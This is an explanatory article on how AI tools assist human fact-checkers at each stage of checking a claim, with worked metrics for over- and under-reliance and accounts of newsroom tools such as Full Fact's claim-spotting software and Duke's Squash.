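# AI assistance for human fact-checkers: where it helps and where it harms, stage by stage

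## The steps of checking a claim and the help AI can give at each

Fact-checkers find out whether a factual claim is true and show readers how they know. Publishers check stories in-house before printing them. Independent organisations such as Full Fact in Britain and PolitiFact in the United States publicly check claims that politicians, newspapers and social media users have already made. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a professional may need several hours or even days to check one claim.

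Software can do part of the work of checking a claim, and now that language models can search the web and write out an argument, it can attempt all of it. Assistance falls between fully manual and fully automatic checking. It means anything an AI system shows a person before that person gives a judgment, from a highlighted sentence in a transcript to a finished verdict with a paragraph of reasons. These kinds of assistance affect readers very differently, and the same system can improve someone's judgment at one step and damage it at another, so each step has to be examined separately.

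### Where the four steps come from

The usual division of fact-checking into stages goes back to a workshop paper, *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014). Vlachos and Riedel went through 221 statements that PolitiFact and the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4 had already checked. They kept the 106 that seemed open to an objective answer and dropped the rest, such as forecasts and claims that a particular law had caused a particular statistic. From the journalists' practice they drew four stages: extract the statements to check, construct suitable questions about them, obtain the answers from relevant sources, and reach a verdict from them.

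Vlachos and Riedel had an engineering reason for dividing fact-checking into stages. A program could instead compare a new claim with old fact-checks and copy the label of the nearest match, but this fails on any claim nobody has checked before, and it gives the user a verdict without analysis. Vlachos and Riedel thought users would trust a verdict only if it came with the kind of analysis journalists provide. A program that works in stages has a better chance of producing that analysis.

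Fact-checkers describe their work in much the same way, though their accounts start earlier and finish later. *The State of Automated Factchecking* (Babakar and Moy, 2016), written for Full Fact, lists monitoring the media, spotting claims, checking them, and creating and publishing the result. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine Central European fact-checkers for *Autonomation, not Automation* and noted that the number and names of the stages vary between studies. Their own list has five, including finding out whether another organisation is already working on the claim. In *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers*, Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022) found that the 2014 stages fitted the accounts of all 19 people they interviewed, most of them Nordic, but warned that the work cannot be reduced to them.

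The division into steps is partly a matter of convenience, and a slightly different one works best for studying assistance: choosing the claim, finding evidence, reasoning about what the evidence shows, and giving a verdict. Finding evidence includes both constructing questions and looking up answers, since an AI assistant with a search engine usually does both together. Reasoning and verdict are separate steps because an assistant can show either without the other. Guo and colleagues similarly separate predicting a verdict from justifying it.

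### One claim through all four steps

Suppose the mayor of Harwick, an invented city, says in a long speech, "Bus ridership grew by 20 percent last year, and we have not raised fares since 2019." A fact-checker starting on the speech doesn't know that the ridership claim is true, or that the fare claim is false because the council raised the single fare from $2.00 to $2.25 in 2023.

The checker first has to notice the sentence in a speech that consists mostly of greetings, promises and opinions. A claim is check-worthy only if evidence could settle it and the answer matters enough to spend time on. "I woke up at 7 am today", an example from Guo and colleagues, is a factual statement for which nobody can collect evidence. Importance is more debatable. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2023) quotes an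 editor at Full Fact whose team asks how widely people have shared a claim, how prominent the speaker is and how much harm the claim could do. On a quiet day, a checker would probably select a mayor's remark about fares. An AI assistant can scan the transcript and highlight the bus sentence, but the highlight doesn't indicate whether the mayor is right.

The sentence makes two claims, and each needs its own evidence. For ridership, the checker needs the number of trips last year and the year before, which the transit authority's annual report gives as 9.6 million and 8.0 million. For fares, the checker needs every price list since 2019, or the minutes of the council meetings that set the prices. The ten fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) stressed primary sources like these, and one avoided citing news articles because the media add their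 own interpretation. An AI assistant can list sources with links and quote the passages relevant to each claim. If it shows no reasoning, verdict or confidence of its own, the help is evidence-only assistance.

The checker then reasons from the documents to an answer. Trips rose from 8.0 million to 9.6 million, an increase of 1.6 million, or 20 percent. The mayor's figure holds if both years cover the same twelve months and the authority did not change how it counts trips in between. The claim about fares does not hold, because the 2023 minutes record a higher single fare and nothing in the speech suggests that the mayor meant only monthly passes.

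Other claims leave more room for argument. Vlachos and Riedel cite a British finance minister, George Osborne, who said that real household disposable income was rising. It had risen in the latest quarter and in the latest full calendar year, but had fallen over the latest two quarters together and over the latest four quarters compared with the four before. Each is a reasonable reading of the same figures. At this step, an assistant can explain which passage matters, how to read it, and what follows from it.

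Verdicts are awkward when a claim is partly true, because checkers who agree on every fact can still reach different ones. On the five-point scale from true to false that Vlachos and Riedel used, the mayor's sentence would rate about half true. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes an automatic checker that splits a claim into its smallest parts and labels the whole claim false if any part is false, so it would label the mayor's sentence false. Warren and colleagues discuss the practice, used by Full Fact and some other organisations, of writing the verdict out in a sentence or more. Such a verdict could be that ridership on Harwick's buses did rise by 20 percent but that the council raised fares in 2023.

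One fact-checker described a claim like this to Procter and colleagues. A television programme had urged people to get vaccinated on the grounds that 90 percent of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated. The checker thought the basic point was right but the number was badly wrong, because the real figure was about 36 percent.

At this last step, an assistant can supply the label, often with a confidence score, a percentage meant to show how likely the label is to be right. One way to get this score is to run the model repeatedly on the same sentence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran their model 50 times, discarded badly formatted answers and used the share of the remaining answers that agreed with the most common rating. Few users could guess from the screen how such a score was calculated. One fact-checker interviewed by Warren and colleagues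 asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?"

### How an error at one step reaches the next

If nobody notices the mayor's sentence, nobody looks up the fares, and the false half goes uncorrected, however well the other steps work. This failure is hard to spot afterwards because there is no wrong verdict to find. A news editor told Procter and colleagues that failing to catch claims that circulate only within one community or area was "a source of enormous frustration".

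Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues point out in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) that if the search never returned the decisive passage, no judge can recover it. In their invented example, checking that the founder of a company called Acme is French by birth takes three passages, one naming Mira as the founder, one giving Alder as Mira's birthplace, and one placing Alder in France. The last passage shares no content word with the claim except the name of the country, so a search on the claim's words may well miss it.

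In Harwick, the checker's verdict depends on what the search returns in place of the council minutes. If it returns nothing about fares, a careful checker writes that the fare part is unproven, which is unhelpful but honest. If it returns a press release from the mayor's office about "frozen fares", the checker reasons correctly from it and calls the whole sentence true. The press release does more harm than an empty search because the error is hard to notice when the verdict has a source and the reasoning from it is sound.

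A checker can also find the right evidence and misread it, for example by finding the minutes but mistaking the 2023 increase for a proposal that the council never adopted. The verdict can be wrong even when the reasoning is sound. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an automatic checker that was given the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence that refutes the claim. The language model judging the evidence reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning, but put "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Anyone who saw only that final verdict would probably have thought the search had failed.

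Later steps can catch errors made in earlier ones. A checker may notice a gap while reasoning about the evidence and search again, and some newsrooms have a second person review the work. A Full Fact fact-checker interviewed by Procter and colleagues said that the reviewer there does almost as much work as the writer, because the reviewer gathers the evidence again from scratch. This takes a lot of work, but a reviewer who only reread the finished text might catch an arithmetic mistake and would have little chance of noticing the missing minutes.

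### Following the AI too much or too little

An AI assistant adds another source of error to this chain, the checker's decision about whether to follow it. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and doing worse than without it. Suppose the assistant has found only the press release and labels the mayor's statement true with 90 percent confidence. A checker who would otherwise have phoned the council accepts the label and moves on.

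Under-reliance means failing to use the AI when it is right. Suppose the assistant quotes the 2023 minutes correctly, but the checker ignores the quotation and trusts the press release instead, because they caught the assistant inventing a source last week.

Over-reliance on AI can happen well before the verdict. A checker who reads only the parts of a transcript that an AI tool has highlighted is relying on the tool too much if the highlights leave out a claim the checker would have noticed in an ordinary reading.

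Telling checkers to trust the assistant less will keep some from following bad advice but lead others to reject good advice, and telling them to trust it more will do the reverse. They need a way to tell, case by case, whether the assistant is right. The kinds of help seem to differ in how easily they can be checked. A checker can open a link to the council minutes and read them, but a verdict of "false, 80 percent" comes with nothing to read. An explanation gives the checker steps to test, but a fluent argument based on the wrong press release may be as persuasive as a sound one. This reasoning is not based on data, and how people respond to each kind of help is an empirical question.

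### The same task in training and testing AI

Companies that build language models also need people to check claims. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and developers use those ratings to steer the model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers also use human ratings to test models and to monitor them in use.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Harwick's buses and it repeats the mayor's sentence word for word. The rater has to find the trip counts and the fare history, work out what they show, and mark the sentence accurate or inaccurate. If the rater misses the fare increase, training may reward the model for a false statement that looks good.

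Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, chose this task because deployed models often produce false statements and human raters already find them hard to check. Their assistant follows much the same steps as a journalist. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and rates each claim and the whole sentence. Eldifrawi and colleagues go further and treat checking public claims and detecting factual errors in AI output as one task for one system.

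The raters in Jain et al. are only partly like fact-checkers. They are given one sentence to assess, so they don't choose what to check. They also come from a general online pool, are not selected for fact-checking skill, and have no editor to debate their judgments with.

Checking an AI's answers is a small case of scalable oversight, the problem of finding methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output they could not reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. A 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues is about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also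 suggest spreading oversight across many inputs.

Fact-checkers have more claims than they can check, and some that they cannot settle without an expert. A rater with a search engine and a little patience can still catch the error about Harwick's fares, but may have little evidence beyond the assistant's word when an answer concerns a fine point of tax law or virology.

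## How to measure whether the help improves checking

The simplest way to test an AI assistant is to give it to some checkers and not to others, then compare how often each group's answers match the reference labels (the answers a study treats as correct). But average accuracy can rise while checkers get worse at catching the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant is usually right, its help on most claims can outweigh serious losses on the few where it is wrong.

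### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A more useful test sorts the claims by whether the AI's own verdict was right and scores people on the two groups separately. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities for this. Among the claims the AI gets right, q1 is the share that people also get right. Among the claims the AI gets wrong, q0 is the share that people get right. If the AI is right on a share a of all claims, people's overall accuracy is

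a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0

Suppose an AI is right on 80 percent of claims (an invented figure), and a newsroom compares how checkers perform when they work unaided, when the AI gives them only evidence, and when it gives them its verdict and reasons.

| Help | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| Evidence only | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Verdict and reasons | 90% | 30% | 78% |

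If the newsroom went by overall accuracy, it would choose to show its checkers the AI's verdict. On claims the AI gets wrong, they would then be right only half as often as they would be without help.

The unaided row is needed because claims an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. A q0 of 60 percent does not indicate over-reliance if people also score 60 percent without the AI. Jain and colleagues make this comparison for over-reliance, but they count under-reliance more loosely, as any wrong answer on a claim the AI gets right.

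Measuring how often people follow the AI is a poor substitute for q1 and q0. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three, with users who follow it two times in three. Suppose the AI judges three true-or-false claims, gets two right, and is overridden once. The checker's accuracy is 100 percent if they override the wrong verdict and 33 percent if they override a correct one, even though they follow the AI equally often in both cases.

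Another approach is to record each person's answer before and after the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures of this kind. Relative AI-reliance is how often people switched their answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. These measures track individual changes of mind, which a comparison between groups cannot do. But they leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Asking people to commit to an answer first may also reduce over-reliance, as it did in research cited by Jain and colleagues, so a study that does this may underestimate over-reliance on a tool that shows its verdict immediately.

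### The AI accuracy at which two kinds of help break even

In the table, showing the verdict gains 10 points over evidence-only assistance where the AI is right and loses 30 points where it is wrong. Which kind of help is better overall depends on how often the AI is right. Write V for the verdict and E for evidence only. They do equally well when

a·q1(V) + (1 − a)·q0(V) = a·q1(E) + (1 − a)·q0(E)

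Moving the terms in a to one side and those in 1 − a to the other gives

a·[q1(V) − q1(E)] = (1 − a)·[q0(E) − q0(V)]

The left bracket is the gain from showing the verdict when the AI is right, and the right bracket is the loss when it is wrong. Solving for a gives

break-even accuracy = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

In this example, showing the AI's verdict breaks even when the AI is right on 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75 percent, of claims. A wrong verdict lowers checkers' accuracy three times as much as a right one raises it, so the AI has to be right three times as often as it is wrong. If the AI is right on 60 percent of claims, checkers who see the verdict would score 66 percent and those who see only the evidence would score 72 percent. If it is right on 90 percent, the scores would be 84 and 78 percent.

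If one option is at least as good as the other on both groups of claims, there is no break-even point. In the table, evidence-only assistance beats no help at any AI accuracy above zero because it raises q1 and does not change q0.

The same formula can compare a kind of help with no help. Compared with unaided checking, showing the verdict gains 15 points when the AI is right and loses 30 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than 67 percent of the time. For older automated aids, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a similar threshold of 70 to 75 percent reliability, below which people may do worse than with no aid. The break-even point changes with the size of the gain and the loss, which depend on the task and on what the screen shows, so that range is not a constant.

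### Why a stronger AI changes the sum

q1 and q0 probably change as the AI improves, although the break-even formula assumes that they stay the same. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to look for a letter T among L-like shapes in cloudy images, while a simulated AI drew a box around what it had supposedly found. Simulating the AI let them set its accuracy anywhere from 50 to 95 percent without changing which images were hard. Even very poor versions helped when they were right, but people became less likely to notice the AI's errors when its accuracy was very high. People also found it much harder to spot a T that the AI had missed than to notice a box around the wrong letter.

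Visual search is very different from checking claims, but other research on automation has found a similar pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Suppose the newsroom's AI improves from 80 to 90 percent accuracy, and checkers who see its verdict come to trust it more, so that q1 rises from 90 to 95 percent and q0 falls from 30 to 10 percent. Their overall accuracy rises from 78 to 86.5 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, the AI now makes 100 errors instead of 200, and the checkers catch 10 of them instead of 60. Readers are better off, because 90 of the AI's errors get through instead of 140. But the checkers now catch only 10 percent of the AI's errors, so they are unlikely to stop a rare serious one.

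A stronger AI could lower overall accuracy. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. A stronger AI improves joint performance if workers judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they may cut their own effort by more than the improvement justifies, and over some range a stronger AI makes the joint result worse. This theoretical result shows only that such a fall is possible.

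The way people are paid can also weaken their checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that people never overrule a correct AI answer (q1 is 100 percent), so the final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses it. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the cost of keeping people checking at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, because careless and careful checkers get almost the same results.

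A stronger AI also makes q0 harder to measure. In a test of 200 claims, an AI that is right 95 percent of the time makes only 10 errors. If people catch 3 of them, the estimate of q0 is 30 percent, with a margin of error close to 30 points either way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately, but one of its own studies found no statistically significant differences in how often people recovered from AI errors.

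One remedy is to choose claims that the AI often gets wrong, measure q1 and q0 on those, and put the AI's accuracy in everyday use into the formula. The estimate is usable if people treat the AI in the test much as they would at work, but they may not if they see it fail often.

### What a perfect router could reach

A newsroom need not use the checker's answer every time. It can also use routing, deciding for each claim whether the AI's answer or the person's answer counts. Shi and colleagues work out how much this could achieve from two further quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of all claims on which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the person is wrong and the AI is right. In terms of the earlier quantities,

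Ω = (1 − a)·q0 and R = a·(1 − q1)

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, so its accuracy would be a + Ω, the maximum for any routing method. This is Ω higher than the AI's accuracy alone and R higher than the person's alone, so routing can improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller of Ω and R.

For the invented newsroom, with the AI at 80 percent, the figures are these.

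| Help | Ω | R | People's accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 20% | 72% | 92% |
| Evidence only | 12% | 16% | 76% | 92% |
| Verdict and reasons | 6% | 8% | 78% | 86% |

Showing the verdict produces the most accurate checkers but the lowest ceiling on the accuracy a router can reach by choosing between the checker's answer and the AI's. These checkers are right more often largely because they agree with the AI more often, and when the two agree, the router has no alternative answer to pick. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap with excess joint error, which is how much more often both are wrong than if their errors were unrelated. In the example, unaided checkers and the AI are both wrong on 8 percent of claims, compared with 5.6 percent expected by chance. When checkers see the verdict, both are wrong on 14 percent, compared with 4.4 percent expected. Shi and colleagues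 also found this pattern in real data, where one kind of help raised overall accuracy while people corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

A high ceiling means only that a gain is possible. No real router is perfect, and one that selects claims for people poorly will send them more of R than of Ω.

### Which baselines to use

In the example, checkers who see the AI's verdict are right 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for unaided checkers and 80 percent for the AI alone. Whether the assistance is a success depends on the comparison. A newsroom whose staff will do the checking anyway can compare aided with unaided checkers to see whether the help is worth giving. To learn whether the people add accuracy, it has to compare aided checkers with the AI alone. Researchers who claim complementarity have to show that aided checkers are more accurate than both, so they have to measure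 both baselines.

Teams of people and AI often fail to beat the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, which puts different tasks on one scale. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23.

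When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone beat people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73 percent) the same across two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, the choice of checkers matters as much as the design of the assistant.

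Results varied widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in how teams compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular newsroom. Teams showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, as in most fact-checking verdicts. When people created something, teams showed a gain of 0.19, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

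Most of those experiments predate the current language models, but the pattern has held up since. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in ten came from an experiment that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done as well without them.

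Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They re-examined the 74 papers and found that participants in the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with such feedback, and teams in those conditions tended to do better relative to the better of the human or the AI working alone. The evidence is tentative because no study deliberately varied the feedback. The objection also applies less to fact-checking, where checkers aren't told the correct answer after each claim.

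Even a study with the right baselines can compare the groups unfairly. Shi and colleagues take the most common answer among several raters as the human answer. On one set of questions, leftover data from an earlier collection gave the unaided group about seven ratings per question, against about three for the assisted groups, and this reversed the apparent effect of the assistance. If raters are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently on true-or-false questions, the majority answer is right 78 percent of the time with three raters and 87 percent with seven. On another set, their software discarded 26 percent of unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, while one assisted interface fixed the format and lost almost none. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the assistance on that set. They corrected both faults, but other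 studies may well contain similar ones.

### Time per claim

An assistant can affect fact-checkers' speed and confidence as well as their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for reviewing the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. People found errors faster with the display and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Reporting only accuracy would have missed the time saved, while time and confidence alone would have suggested that people's judgment had improved.

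Saving time is valuable, but a checker who works faster with the same accuracy also produces more wrong verdicts per hour. A checker who takes 6 minutes per claim and is right 72 percent of the time produces 7.2 right verdicts and 2.8 wrong ones in an hour. If help cuts the time to 4 minutes without changing accuracy, the checker produces 10.8 right verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones in an hour. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does and whether the newsroom uses the saved time to check more claims or to recheck the same ones.

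Checking times with and without assistance are comparable only if raters check the same claims. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. In the next ten experiments, nine of them with assistance, the average was about 14. The assistance may not be the reason for the slower pace, because those ten experiments used only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75 percent or less, and these may take longer to check.

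### When the reference label is wrong

All of these measures assume that the reference label is correct. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90 percent accurate, which is a reasonable standard, but the remaining errors can still distort results. The effect on average accuracy is modest. If 10 percent of true-or-false labels are wrong at random, a real 10-point difference in accuracy between two groups is measured as 8 points.

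The damage to q0 can be much worse. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and 100 labels are wrong, spread evenly. The AI's verdict then disagrees with the label on 140 claims: 95 where the AI is right and the label is wrong, and 45 where the AI is wrong and the label is right. More than two thirds of the AI's apparent errors are therefore correct answers, and this share grows as the AI becomes more accurate. On those 95 claims, checkers who rightly agree with the AI look over-reliant, while those who wrongly overrule it look vigilant.

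Rechecking the 140 disputed claims by hand would remove most of the problem with modest effort. It would miss the 5 claims where the AI and the label are wrong in the same way, so a careful team would also recheck a sample of the claims where the two agree. These shared errors will be more common if the people who wrote the labels used a similar AI. Jain and colleagues expect good labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, because experts will find it harder to tell whether the AI's answer or their own is better.

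### When the verdict is wrong but the evidence is sound

Sorting claims by the AI's final verdict also hides what happened at the earlier steps. Suppose the assistant is checking a statement by the mayor of Harwick. It finds the 2023 council minutes and quotes the fare increase correctly, but then labels the statement true. The researchers count this claim as "AI wrong". A checker who sees only the quotation marks the statement false, which raises q0. The checker seems to have resisted a bad assistant, but actually made good use of the evidence the assistant found.

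Jain and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own measure of over-reliance. It matters most for evidence-only assistance, where people never see the verdict used to group the claims. The opposite error is also possible. If an assistant reaches the right verdict from an irrelevant press release, a checker who rejects the press release and remains unsure counts as under-reliant.

The AI verdict that a study scores may not be the one that shaped the help raters received. Shi and colleagues sorted questions by answers the models had given on their own, outside the sessions with raters. On two of the eight datasets, the models had a search engine when they gave those answers but not when they assisted people.

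A better record would note, for each claim, whether the assistant found the decisive passage, quoted it accurately, reasoned validly from it and reached the right verdict. A study could then compare checkers who saw sound evidence with checkers who saw misleading evidence, whatever the final label. Making this record is slow because somebody has to read the sources. A team that can't do it for every claim could start with the claims the AI got wrong, since q0 depends only on those.

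## Choosing which claims to check

Politicians, newspapers and broadcasters make far more claims in a day than a newsroom could read, so fact-checkers use software to look for the ones worth checking. The main risk is that the software misses some of these claims, since it doesn't give verdicts that could mislead a checker.

### How claim-spotting software works

Full Fact builds and uses such tools. Its 2025 publication *How AI can help fact checkers* describes software that monitors newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and the official record of the British Parliament. The software transcribes speech, in real time for events such as televised debates.

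The software then splits the text into sentences. A classifier, a model that sorts things into fixed categories, labels the claims by type, such as claims about a quantity, a cause or the future. Full Fact built the classifier by further training BERT, a Google language model, on its own labelled examples. The software drops predictions because nobody can verify them. Sorting claims by type cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. The Harwick mayor's sentence about ridership and fares would probably get through, but a promise that the city will have the country's best buses by 2030 would not.

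Other models identify who is making the claim and what it is about. Each claim gets a check-worthiness score, an estimate of how likely it is to be worth a checker's time. Every morning, checkers see the highest-scoring claims under each topic. For long videos, Full Fact has started using generative models, the kind behind chatbots, to find passages that make specific health claims, give advice or use emotive language. In one two-hour podcast, the tool located the section with vaccine misinformation, so checkers did not have to sit through the rest.

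A separate tool looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Sentences with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

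The result is 1 for parallel arrows and 0 for arrows at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real sentence vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Full Fact found that this method often confused different people or places. "Bus ridership in Harwick grew by 20 percent" would have almost the same vector as the same sentence about another town, though a fact-check of one is useless for the other. Full Fact therefore added entity recognition, which picks out the people, organisations and numbers in each sentence so the software can compare them. It also added a tagger that marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, and trained a neural network to estimate how likely two sentences are to match. More recently, it started using a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages.

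Even a correct match can mislead. Suppose a fact-checker confirmed in 2022 that Harwick had not raised fares since 2019, and the mayor repeats the sentence after the 2023 increase. The wording still matches, but the claim is now false. Matching is the only part of this step that shows the checker a verdict, so somebody has to confirm that the old fact-check still applies.

Full Fact uses generative models for questions such as who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean essentially the same thing. It never uses them to decide whether a claim is true, because it thinks no model can do that reliably. Full Fact wrote this in February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. However good the models are, the rule also keeps their output easy to check. A checker can confirm who said what by reading one passage, but would have to do the whole fact-check to confirm a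 verdict.

### What newsrooms report

In early 2025, Full Fact's tools processed about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, and over 40 organisations in 30 countries used them. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) gives lower figures for 2025, with 29 organisations in 14 countries. For 2024, Full Fact (2024) reported 45 organisations in 26 countries.

Lost funding probably explains much of the fall. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) describes a pilot in which more than 25 Arab organisations used the tools, then lost access in 2025 after Google cut its funding. Fact-checkers do not seem to be turning away from AI in general. Poynter (2026), which runs the International Fact-Checking Network, surveyed 141 fact-checking organisations in 71 countries, and 53.3 percent said they had built AI tools into their work.

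Fifteen of the Arab organisations answered surveys before and after using the tools. Thirteen said the tools made it significantly faster and easier to find claims to check. Before the pilot, only one could usually do its daily media monitoring in under an hour; afterwards, eight could extract claims that quickly. Twelve said they could now check speeches live, including seven that could not at all before. These are users' own estimates, and organisations that liked the tools may have been more likely to reply, but the changes are large.

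Other organisations report similar gains. Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Argentina, launched Chequeabot in 2018 to scan media transcripts for claims. Poynter reported in a 2021 newsletter, citing its own 2019 article, that roughly one in five of Chequeado's fact-checks started with a claim the bot had found. According to PolitiFact, the technology chief of Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking site, said its ClaimHunter tool saves 90 percent of the time spent on political monitoring.

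The Chequeabot figure includes claims the staff would have found anyway, so the bot's real contribution may be smaller than one in five. A newsroom that saves 90 percent of its monitoring time can still miss important claims if the tool leaves them out.

### Squash, an attempt at instant fact-checking

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University tried to go further and show fact-checks to viewers while a politician was still speaking. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and later ran the lab, had wanted such a system since 2007. His *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (2021) looks back on four years of work.

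Squash sent audio from a speech to a Google service that turned it into text. ClaimBuster, an algorithm from the University of Texas at Arlington, then filtered out sentences that contained no factual claim. Squash compared the remaining sentences with a database of published fact-checks and, if it found a match, displayed a summary on the screen. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) calls ClaimBuster the first system for detecting check-worthy claims.

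Every stage introduced errors. When a former governor of Iowa described a "powerful storm that swept through Iowa", the transcript read "armpit sweat". The matching software once paired a remark by President Trump about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about road permits, because both contained the word "years". *Squash report card* (Adair, 2020) reports that Squash showed 14 relevant fact-checks and 20 irrelevant ones during the State of the Union address in February 2020.

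The Duke team responded by returning the final decision to an editor, who used a tool called Gardener to pick the best suggested match or reject them all. This dealt with bad matches but couldn't supply missing ones. During a news conference by President Biden, Squash found only two matches in more than an hour, because most of what he said was not close to any published fact-check. Adair's colleagues thought Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, over many topics, to work well. The team could not use it for state and local events.

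Better software has since eased the matching problem. Vykopal, Hyben and Moro (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, found that language models could filter out many of the irrelevant fact-checks a search returns. But there is still a shortage of fact-checks. If nobody has checked a false claim about fares, Harwick's mayor could repeat it every week without setting off an alert.

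### How fact-checkers set priorities

Software that scores check-worthiness needs a standard for what is worth checking, and people disagree about that. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a research survey, calls priority a subjective decision. It lists harmfulness and public interest among the criteria that researchers use, and notes that a high-priority claim may have no available evidence for or against it.

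*Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023) cites research on widely shared COVID-19 claims in which estimates of check-worthiness varied substantially with how researchers worded the labelling question. Whether a claim is worth checking can differ for society at large, fact-checkers and a vulnerable community. For example, a rumour about one clinic might matter a great deal to the people who use it but very little to anyone else.

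Some developers avoid the question by learning from what fact-checkers have done. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* describes a dataset of political debates that labels sentences by whether fact-checkers had checked them. This approach takes little effort and reflects real decisions, but it treats every unchecked sentence as unimportant. If fact-checkers overlooked a kind of claim, a model trained on their choices will probably miss it too.

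Cunliffe-Jones (2026), who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, proposes choosing claims by the harm they are likely to cause. The model combines earlier research on the effects of false information with evidence about the claim, how its audience responded and the setting in which it could cause harm. A November 2025 newsletter of the International Fact-Checking Network reports that Full Fact has built this model into its software as a harm score. This brings the software closer to the questions Full Fact's editors already ask about a claim. It also makes the score harder to test, because harm depends on what people do after hearing a claim, which a transcript does not record.

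### False alarms and missed claims

The simple case for using AI at this step is that a checker can dismiss a useless flag in seconds, while a flag on a false claim that nobody had noticed means the newsroom can correct it. It therefore seems sensible to set the software to flag more sentences rather than fewer.

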